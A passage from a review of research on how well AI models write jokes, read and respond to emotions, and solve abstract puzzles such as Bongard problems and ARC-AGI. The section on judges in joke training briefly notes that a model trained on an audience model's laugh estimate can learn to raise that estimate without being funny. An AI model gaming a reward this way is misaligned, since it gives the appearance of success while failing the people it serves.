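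### Models as judges of jokes

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, so some researchers use models as judges. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, ran a tournament between nine models, all of which wrote jokes for the same 700 prompts. For every prompt and every pair of models, Llama 3.3 70B picked the funnier joke or declared a tie, and named the comic techniques that made the winner work. This produced 25,200 verdicts. Ajayi and Mitra converted them into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

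*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

On the 400 more varied prompts, GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1,315, followed by Kimi K2 with 1,242 and HumorGen, a small model trained on jokes, with 1,098. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,024. These ratings imply that GPT-5 would beat HumorGen about 78% of the time. When GPT-5's jokes lost, the judge's most common criticism was that they were clichéd.

Llama didn't favour its own jokes, which it ranked eighth. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, put only two of the 36 pairs of models in a different order. People checked just 90 pairs of jokes. Their agreement with one another was 0.42, on a similar scale to the comedians', and 0.43 when Ajayi and Mitra added Llama's verdicts, so Llama agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias for or against particular models. No human writers took part, so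 the tournament can't show whether GPT-5 is funnier than a person.

Another experiment gives more reason to worry about model judges. In *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) had five Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, write jokes on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the models exactly in order of size, but human raters found no significant overall difference. The jokes' length and the order in which they were presented also strongly influenced the judge. When the analysis included only themes on which the human raters agreed, the largest model did have a significant advantage (*p* = 0.039), so size may matter, though much less than the judge's ranking suggests.

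Biases like these become a bigger problem when developers use a judge to train a model. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model to be funny in ordinary conversation. One source of reward was an audience model that estimated the probability of a laughing response. A model trained this way can learn whatever raises that estimate, whether or not it would make a person laugh.

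### What HumorGen implies about general ability

HumorGen, the model that came third in the tournament, has only 7 billion parameters. To train it, Ajayi and Mitra took 1,200 prompts from the joke-writing contest and had two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, write jokes in six comic personas. These included the Cynic, who attacks hypocrisy, and the Absurdist, who uses dream logic. The researchers used personas to counteract the narrowing of output. Llama then ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and they trained HumorGen on the top ten, or 12,000 jokes in total.

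HumorGen's training prompts were all headlines or word pairs, but its test covered eight kinds of prompt, including everyday situations, abstract concepts and quotations. It ranked third of 15 models, behind GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 (its teacher model) but ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model with 120 billion parameters. In another tournament, an untuned Qwen model of the same size had a rating of 524, which implies that HumorGen would beat it about 96% of the time.

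Training the small model on its teacher models' reasoning as well as their jokes usually made it worse, because it tended to explain the joke, as GPT-5 did with the clean install joke. Extra training on preferences between jokes didn't help. When Ajayi and Mitra trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They attribute the drop to the difference between jokes written to be performed and jokes written to be read.

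Another possibility is that Llama favours the kind of joke it selected for training. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had no part in choosing the training jokes, also ranked HumorGen highly, but the two judges may favour similar jokes. The human check covered only 60 pairs. Llama agreed with the consensus of three people on 35 of them, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight, if each guess had a 50% chance of being right. So it isn't certain that people would also prefer HumorGen's jokes to Gemini's.

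If they would, the result counts against the idea that a model's jokes can only be as good as its general ability allows, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is surely far better than a 7-billion-parameter model at most other tasks. A fairly small amount of well-chosen training would then be enough to break the usual link between joke writing and other abilities, which would make joke writing at least partly separable in the statistical sense. Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared 12 models with human writers on a story-writing task. The weaker group of models scored significantly lower for humour than people or the stronger models, and the study suggested that a grasp of humour might emerge only in larger models.

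HumorGen is much weaker evidence than JAPE that joke writing is separable in engineering. JAPE had only a word list and some templates, whereas HumorGen's small model had learned from general text what headlines mean and what people find embarrassing before it saw any of the 12,000 jokes. Those jokes also came from two larger general models. Only one of those models, Kimi-K2, was ranked, and it still placed above HumorGen with Llama as the judge. Two other small models trained for humour came 12th and last, so specialising in jokes isn't enough by itself. HumorGen may show that imitating good jokes takes much less general ability than inventing them. Testing whether joke writing requires any general ability would mean training a network on jokes and the facts behind them, without the broad language training that HumorGen started with.

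## How well models read emotions and respond to them

Psychologists have written tests of emotional intelligence with right and wrong answers, so researchers can compare models with people more directly on emotion than on humour. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's right answers come from appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion follows from a particular way of judging a situation. Relief follows from judging that something unpleasant is over, so it is the natural answer here.

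A companion test covers how to manage emotions. In one question, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the options are to have fun with his old friends, concentrate on his work, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. For this test, the designers had experts judge which action would be most effective.

### Six models and five tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave these two tests and three others to six models, including ChatGPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so machines could already beat the human average on these tests by the end of 2024.

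Guessing would score about 27% across the five tests. Four of them have one right answer among four or five options. The fifth offers four thoughts, two of them healthy. The test-taker picks two and gets half a point for each healthy one, so guessing would average 50%.

The people tested were mostly students, along with some university staff and online workers, so 56% is not an expert score. Two of the tests ask what the test-taker would personally think or do. In one item, a boss complains about neglected projects just after the test-taker has finished a very important one. Someone who would brood about the boss's unfairness loses points for saying so, even if they know that brooding doesn't help. A model has no boss and can simply choose the healthier thought. Part of the 25-point gap may therefore exist because people don't always do what they know is sensible.

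The format also helps the models, because choosing the correct reply from five is easier than thinking of a good one, as people must when a friend is in distress. The stories also put into words what an observer would have to notice. In one, Rachel's heart beats faster as her favourite band plays, and she closes her eyes and wishes the moment could last forever. HumorBench's written descriptions of cartoons gave models the same kind of help.

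These tests and their answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. To check for deeper knowledge, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new items, with answers, for all five tests and gave both versions to 467 people. The new versions were about as hard as the originals. People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46, which the researchers call strong, although scores on one version account for only about 21% of the variation in scores on the other. Short tests are imprecise, so scores on even two good versions would not agree perfectly. ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the original items and received corrections, but it still had to invent situations in which one answer was better than the others.

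### Naming a feeling and responding to it

Later tests include open conversation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACET, a benchmark of 480 items in English and Chinese, and tests nine models from 2025 on it. Three hundred of the items have a fixed answer, and in many of these the model has to choose from a list of 62 emotions.

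The hardest items concern hidden emotions. In one, Mary discovers that her husband has been deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He says he was only clearing his phone's memory, and she replies that since he and his ex are chatting so happily, perhaps he would like her to leave them to it. The experts' answer is dissatisfaction or anger. No model got more than 38.3% of the hidden-emotion items right in English.

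The scoring is strict, so 38% is a better result than it sounds. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and she asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models said that she felt grievance, while the experts said aversion or dissatisfaction. "Grievance" is wrong but close, and it earned no more credit than "joy" would have. A third of the hidden-emotion items also have more than one emotion in the answer. Guessing a single emotion at random from the 62 labels would succeed less than 2% of the time. Lv and colleagues don't compare the models with people, so their results don't show whether an ordinary reader would do better than 38%.

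The models did much better in Chinese than in English. GPT-5 got 57.6% of the hidden emotions right in Chinese and 31.9% in English. The researchers chose the 62 labels partly for their relevance to how people express emotion in Chinese. They checked the English labels by translating them back into Chinese, but the distinctions between similar labels may still be less natural in English.

Some of the answers are also debatable. In one item, the best man has seen the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party. The bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom. The official answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom is marked wrong, though many thoughtful people would surely choose it.

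In the conversational part of FACET, a user describes a problem and the models reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the nine models, compared the replies in pairs, and the researchers converted its preferences into chess-style ratings. The ratings for English were as follows.

| Model | Fixed-answer items | Hidden emotions | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 38.3% | 1,041 |
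| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 33.3% | 1,079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 30.8% | 1,080 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 30.6% | 1,089 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 23.3% | 1,263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 1,164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 24.7% | 1,150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 24.2% | 891 |

In English, GPT-5 came second on the fixed-answer items but eighth in conversation. Kimi K2 came first in conversation, despite coming sixth on the fixed-answer items. When the judge compared the two directly, it chose GPT-5 only 1.4% of the time. In Chinese, GPT-5 also came second on the fixed-answer items, and it came last in conversation.

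In one example, a woman had prepared a candlelit dinner for her anniversary, but her husband came home late without a gift. He had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao pointed out that he could remember someone else's occasion but had forgotten hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then suggested ways to communicate with him and listed possible solutions.

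GPT-5 has a strength that its average score doesn't show. In English, it ranked second at emotion regulation, which means suggesting ways to cope that suit the situation, but last at sounding natural and at matching the user's tone. Its problem apparently came more from sounding like a consultant than from failing to help. The judge, Gemini, also penalised replies of more than about 300 English words. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it ranked only seventh in English conversation.

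Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models is fragmented. The rank correlation between the fixed-answer scores and the conversation ratings is about −0.3 in each language. But with nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so it could be strongly negative or moderately positive.

### Predicting what one person wants

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real conversations. Eleven adults in the United States talked with anonymous chatbots about assigned topics such as debt or dating. They tagged their emotions as they talked, then reviewed every turn and answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot's reply did and what they wanted it to do, such as ask a follow-up question. They also wrote their own reply, then compared it with the chatbot's original reply and a second one the chatbot wrote after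 learning their preferences.

Eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read the conversations one turn at a time and tried to predict the person's answers. These models make the study the most up-to-date of the four, although they date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two replies the person preferred, and what the person wanted the reply to do.

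| Model | Preferred reply | Wanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.7% | 77.4% |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 59.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 82.1% |
| Mistral Large | 51.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.2% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4 | 46.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45.0% | 81.7% |

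The two Opus models were the best at predicting the preferred reply but the worst at predicting the wanted behaviour. Lubrano and colleagues call the latter a first-person judgement and conclude that emotionally intelligent behaviour "decomposes into separable capabilities".

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.36, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3. The negative correlation depends on the two Opus models, which come from the same developer and probably share much of their training. Without them, the correlation is about +0.17.

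Across all 2,200 combinations of a model and a conversation, the correlation is −0.10. So many observations make it very unlikely that this is pure chance, but it means that one score accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other. Errors of measurement also push correlations towards zero. If two scores have a true correlation of *r*, and reliabilities of *a* and *b* on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected correlation is

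*r* × √(*ab*).

For example, if two measures each have a reliability of 0.3 and their true correlation is 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.15. Errors of this kind can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, but they make it hard to distinguish a moderate relationship from none. Comparing models of similar ability also weakens correlations.

Preferences between replies seem hard to measure reliably. In a small pilot, three people tried to predict the original participants' answers for seven of the conversations. They chose the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, the lowest score being no better than guessing. The models averaged 54% on the same conversations. The three people also hardly agreed with one another (kappas from −0.02 to 0.23). One of them had taken part in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later matched only 60% of their own earlier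 preferences. That is a single conversation, but it suggests that Opus 4.7's 64.6% may not be far below what anyone could achieve.

The Opus models may also have led simply because they could recognise which reply was written by a human. One of the three replies was the participant's own, and people probably tend to prefer what they have written themselves. If they always did, a model that recognised and chose the human reply, then guessed between the other two, would be right in 83% of comparisons without understanding the person at all. A model that preferred polished machine prose would do worse than chance, as three of the eleven did. Scoring the models only on comparisons between the two machine-written replies would test this explanation.

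The Opus models' advantage isn't due to chance, because one of them best predicted the preferred replies for seven of the eleven participants. So a model can be relatively good at one emotional task and relatively bad at another. But two related models are not enough to show that the skills are independent in models generally.

The models' overall scores are close, ranging from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, but the models are not interchangeable. Their accuracy at predicting preferred replies varies by almost 20 points. The overall score averages measures on which different models do well, so their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out.

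Emotional skills may not be separable from general intelligence, even if they are separable from one another. All eleven models are general systems, and Lubrano and colleagues don't compare the models' emotional scores with their scores in science or mathematics.

### Supportive replies and general ability

*HEART* (2026), a study by the healthcare AI company Hippocratic AI and researchers at three universities, does make this comparison. It uses 300 conversations in which someone seeks emotional support, most of them from an existing collection. Each conversation stops at an emotionally important moment, and 16 models and three people each write the next reply. The people come from a group of 12 that includes clinicians and ordinary online workers. Raters then choose between two replies at a time, without knowing who wrote them.

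Across 15 of the models, ratings for supportive replies correlated at 0.70 with an index of general ability covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. This is about what the scaling view would predict, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Much of the relationship comes from three Llama models that did poorly on both measures, and without them the correlation falls to about 0.41.

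General ability doesn't fully determine how well a model responds to emotions. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored 65 on the general index, but their ratings imply that o3's reply would beat Gemini's about two times in three. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 42 on the index but had a higher rating for support than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60. This could be because, after the text-prediction stage of training, developers differ in how they teach a model to talk to users.

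GPT-5 came first in *HEART* but eighth or last in FACET's conversations. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. *HEART* told models to act as a supportive listener, acknowledge feelings and reply in one to three sentences, which left GPT-5 no room for a list of solutions. If so, its low rating in FACET mostly reflects its default style, which a short instruction can change, and is weak evidence that it lacks a separate ability to comfort people. The judges and conversations also differed, so confirming this would require an experiment that varied only the instructions.

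### When people prefer the model's reply

When human raters in *HEART* compared a model's reply with a human one, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. In the overall ranking, eight models placed above even the best of the three human replies to each conversation. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second, which is a reason to replicate the study independently.

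The human writers were strangers who joined someone else's conversation and wrote about 40 words. This makes for a fair comparison with a model doing the same task, but it leaves out most of what a friend would bring. The human writers also used a wider mix of approaches, such as reframing a problem or offering a different perspective, while models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. A reader who sees only one reassuring message from a model can't tell that the next person would receive much the same one.

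The models did less well when the person seeking help was angry or distrustful. In 20 conversations that the researchers had rewritten to be hostile, the leading models only equalled the average human. The human writers were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat reassurance that had already failed. Twenty conversations are too few to measure the difference well, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

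Language models also served as judges in *HEART*, and agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5%). In conversations where the raters had no clear consensus, agreement fell to 61.3%. When model judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm replies that could have been written for anyone. Using such judges in training may therefore make models even more generically warm.

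Raters in these comparisons don't know which replies come from a machine, but people who use a chatbot for support usually know they are talking to one. This matters because people rate the same reply lower when they are told a machine wrote it, as Rubin and colleagues found in experiments published in 2025.

Blind ratings are better for testing whether a model can write a supportive message, because they exclude prejudice against machines, but labelled ratings are better for predicting how supported a user will feel. The model's lead of 11 percentage points in *HEART* could shrink or disappear if the raters knew who had written what.

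### Feeling supported and being helped

Recognising a person's feelings, making them feel supported and helping them are three different things. A reply to a friend who wrote "Fine, go without me" may correctly treat the friend as hurt but be so clumsy that it makes things worse. Another reply may comfort the friend but encourage them to keep sulking. Anthropic's experiment with the user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters is a more serious example, since the more loving reply was less helpful.

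The tests used by Schlegel and colleagues measure knowledge of feelings and of sensible ways to handle them. In HEART, onlookers rather than the people who needed support judged how supportive a reply seemed, and the study distinguishes perceived empathy from how supported someone feels. FACET used a model to judge its conversations. The participants in AttuneBench talked about their own lives, but with older chatbots, and the newer models only predicted their reactions. None of the four studies therefore measured how supported people felt by the newest models it tested.

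AttuneBench comes closest to measuring an outcome, because participants rated their mood before and after each conversation. Positive feelings rose noticeably in 71 of the 200 conversations without a similar rise in negative ones, and the reverse happened in 40. Neither changed clearly in 78, and both shifted in the other 11. These figures can't show whether the chatbots helped, because the assigned topics included war and breakups, and no comparison group discussed them with a friend or wrote about them in a diary. More than half of the conversations were with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

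In one part of FACET, models read about a troubled person and rate their risk of suicide on a five-level scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in English, with 72.2%. Most models tended to overestimate the risk when the signs were mixed, for example when someone complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. The score counts a false alarm the same as a missed danger, although a false alarm may annoy or frighten someone and a missed danger can be fatal. A model with a lower score could therefore be safer if it misses fewer real dangers.

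Accuracy may also vary between users. In AttuneBench, all eleven models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants who reported a mental health diagnosis. On a measure that gives partial credit for similar emotions, the models averaged 0.20 for these participants and 0.31 for the others. This gap would matter if it held generally, because people with anxiety or depression have more reason to seek support. But the two groups had only six and five people, so the gap may reflect the habits of a few individuals.

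### What a text test leaves out

All four studies use only text, which makes their tests harder than real life in one respect, because they remove evidence that people normally use. Someone can say "Fine, go without me" brightly, or quietly after a long pause. A listener would know from the voice whether the speaker minded, which a reader has to work out from context.

Schlegel and colleagues took one of their tests from a larger set that also measures how well people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues, but they did not use the nonverbal part. They report that automatic systems now match human accuracy at recognising emotions from video and audio. If so, that is further evidence that engineers can build systems that perceive emotions without human-level general intelligence.

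Speaking also requires good timing. People usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, according to research reviewed in *HEART*. OpenAI's o3, which had the third-highest rating in the study, typically took almost 14 seconds to begin its reply. That delay would matter little in writing, but on the phone, a person who had just said they felt like giving up would hear almost 14 seconds of silence. Faster models such as GPT-5, which began in about 0.7 seconds, avoid this problem. But a voice also has to convey calm or concern through pitch and pace, which ratings of transcripts can't measure.

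The largest omission from these studies is probably long-term relationships. The longest conversation in AttuneBench had 11 turns, and in *HEART* each writer contributed a single reply. A friend may know that the last three cancelled plans all fell on the same person's birthday, or that a particular joke always helps. Lubrano and colleagues gave models each participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation, but this didn't improve most models' overall scores. A profile contains hardly any of what two people learn about each other over several years, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could use a shared past. To find out, researchers would have to let the same people return to the same model for months, then compare their wellbeing with that of people who had talked to someone else.

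## How well models find abstract patterns from a few examples

Understanding jokes and feelings requires a lot of knowledge about people. Researchers who want to test intelligence with as little of that knowledge as possible often use abstract patterns. Mikhail Bongard published a famous set in his 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*. Each Bongard problem has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state a rule that separates the two groups.

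In problem 75, every drawing contains an arc and a triangle. In the six on the left, the triangle lies on the hollow side of the arc, and in the six on the right, it lies on the bulging side. A solver might first wonder whether the triangles differ in size or position, and has to drop each idea when a drawing contradicts it. Finding the rule is harder than checking it once someone has stated it.

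In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter placed the skill of solving Bongard problems close to the core of pure intelligence, if there is such a thing. One reason to agree is that the solver often has to invent the feature that distinguishes the two groups of shapes. Problem 19 separates shapes with a horizontal "neck" from shapes with a vertical one. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues note in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) that a solver is unlikely to have met this concept before.

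What matters in one drawing also depends on the others. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) gives the example of problem 52, in which the arrows on the left point in different directions and those on the right point the same way. Someone who saw only the left side might think the rule was about curves. The solver therefore has to start thinking before they have finished looking. Hofstadter believed that perception and thought are generally connected in this way.

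### Language, programs and people

Langenfeld and colleagues compared models with people on 99 of the original problems. The scores for people and for OpenAI's o1 come from an earlier study by Wüst and colleagues.

| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Five best people, on average | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs | 51 |
| Average person | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 |
| o1 | 43 |
| GPT-4o with programs | 31 |
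| GPT-4o | 24 |

In the versions "with programs", the model looks at the drawings and proposes 12 possible rules. For each rule, it writes short programs to sort the drawings. Suppose the rule is that the shapes on the left are elongated and those on the right are compact. A program can measure how close each shape is to a circle, but the point where "compact" should begin is hard to guess, so the system tries 15 values and keeps the one that sorts the drawings best. If no program sorts at least 90% of the drawings correctly, the model falls back on reasoning in words.

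Programs and words had different strengths. In a separate test, Claude received the correct rule and had to say which side some new drawings belonged to. Programs did better than words on spatial rules (79% correct to 74%), but words did better on conceptual rules (90% to 86%). Words also did better on rules about number (88% to 76%), which is surprising because computers count so well. Langenfeld and colleagues suggest that the hard part is dividing each drawing into the parts to be counted.

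The combined system solved only four more problems than the average person, and the best people did much better than it did. Some of its improvement over Claude alone may come from having 12 attempts at the rule and a way to choose between them. It failed problem 75 because Claude never proposed the right rule. Models had done about as well as people on earlier problems about triangles and about hollow shapes, so Claude apparently had both concepts but didn't combine them.

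Claude may also have memorised some of the answers, since the problems and their solutions have been public for decades. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the left and right sides, and Claude still sorted about 84% of the drawings correctly, the same as before. But they did this only in the test where Claude already had the rule. Having memorised a rule would still help a model when it had to find the rule itself, and swapping the sides wouldn't reveal this.

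Testing the old rules with new pictures is a better check. Pawlonka and colleagues built 5,400 problems from 49 of Bongard's concepts, using realistic pictures made by an image generator and then checked by people. The concept "vertical" might appear as a tree, a building and a standing figure, because a solver shown too many trees might think the rule was "nature" or "green".

InternVL2.5, the best of four open models, chose the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from 16. Guessing would score 50% and about 6%. If the model either knew a concept or guessed blindly, these scores would mean it knew 82% of the concepts in the first case but only 54% in the second. So it must have had partial knowledge, enough to reject one random alternative but often not enough to reject 15. The models in both studies are too old to show how well the best systems of late 2026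 can solve Bongard problems.

### From coloured grids to games

Researchers have tested newer models much more thoroughly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 as a measure of "general fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver works out the rule from these pairs and applies it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In one puzzle of this type, several shapes are scattered over the grid, and the rule is to remove the top and bottom ones.

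The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and what symmetry is. ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit that runs the tests, launched the second version in March 2025, keeping the format but making the rules more complex. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that describes this version, says that every puzzle should be unique, so that nobody can prepare for it, and that ordinary people should be able to solve it without training.

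The third version of ARC-AGI replaced the puzzles with games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers made hundreds of these games by hand, and the player receives no instructions, rules or stated goals. Solvers had all the evidence from the start in the first two versions, but now the player has to gather it by trying things, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they need.

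| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best competition entry | 2024 | 54% |
| 1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | Late 2024 | 88% |
| 2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro with refinement | Late 2025 | 54% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| 3 | Best model at release | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
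| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

Each new version was at first very hard for the models that had mastered the previous one, but scores then rose quickly. On the second version, they went from 3% to over 90% in about 14 months. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition, which limited how much computation each entry could use, reached 24% on a private set of puzzles. It identifies the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system writes a candidate solution to each puzzle, checks it and improves it. Claude did much the same with its programs for the Bongard problems. According to ARC Prize, a commercial system that used refinement with Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at about $30 per puzzle.

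The two scores for Astra differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so they still fit. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which, on the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level.

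The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The standard harness kept only a page of notes after each move, which would also make an unfamiliar game hard for a person. Astra therefore probably had less trouble finding the rules of a game than keeping track of what it had already found.

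The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember earlier moves, though ARC Prize thinks a future human-level system should be able to manage with the standard one. No higher score seems to have appeared in either harness by early October 2026.

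ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even models that could win would need far more trial and error than people.

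Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented an algebra-like shorthand for the objects in each game and the effects of each action, and wrote plans such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. Winning in so few moves would be hard without a fairly accurate model of the game. But the games suit this approach, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

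### Whether a right answer shows the human rule

A solver can give the right answer to a grid puzzle without finding the rule its designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the answer and the rule, then classed each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

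In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping coloured shapes. Claude instead picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them. This shortcut works in the examples because the other shapes cover part of the bottom one, which gives it the lowest density. It would fail if the bottom shape were a nearly complete square and the top one a thin cross.

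Other shortcuts depended on how the researchers presented the puzzles. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The choice of digit for each colour is arbitrary, so a person looking at coloured squares couldn't have made this mistake.

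With Python tools available, o3 answered 76% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 73% for people. But for about 27% of its correct answers, the rule it stated was unintended or wrong. Beger and colleagues put the figure for people at 7%, but couldn't classify the rules for 19% of people's correct answers. Excluding those answers raises the human figure to about 9%, about a third of o3's.

The rule a model stated might not be the one it used, though for each model the stated rule matched the answer grid in over 90% of cases. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that uses a shortcut on one attempt may therefore still have the intended concept.

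Counting right answers overestimated the models' grasp of the rules when the puzzles were in digits, but underestimated it when the models saw pictures of the grids. With pictures, o3 gave the right answer only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It often found the rule but misjudged the size of the grid or the position of a shape.

Beger and colleagues also tried replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the main ARC-AGI puzzles. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version and from 23% to 15% on the second. They suspect that models have become too dependent on the digits after training on so many ARC puzzles. The symbols may instead be harder for a model to read, but even then, part of GPT-5.2's score depended on something unrelated to the rule. Nobody appears to have published the same test for Sol or Astra,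 so it is unclear how much of Sol's 92.5% depends on the digits.

Testing the same rule many times can reveal shortcuts without anyone's explanation having to be read. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight open reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

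If the model either had the rule and always applied it correctly or didn't have it at all, both of those figures would be 63%. If it instead had the same independent 63% chance on every grid, it would solve at least one of the ten almost every time, but all ten only

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%

of the time. The real figures lie between these extremes. The model probably had the full rule for some puzzles and only a partial rule for many others. Careless mistakes matter too: a solver who always knew the rule but got one grid in 20 wrong would get all ten right on just 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues don't report how people do on the new puzzles, so it is hard to say how much worse than a person's the model's 23% is.

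The model did best on puzzles about position, solving 83% of those that involved finding the centre. It did worst on puzzles about counting (33%) and about whether things are the same or different (36%). Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity after it read the examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity, even when the grids looked quite different. This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than the look of a grid, although the study doesn't show that it uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

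### Whether finding patterns is separable

Small systems can do surprisingly well at such puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, a network with 18 million parameters and no knowledge of language, only on their new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right, compared with 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, a general model nearly 1,800 times its size. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77% right and solved all ten grids on 58% of the puzzles, outperforming every general model in the study.

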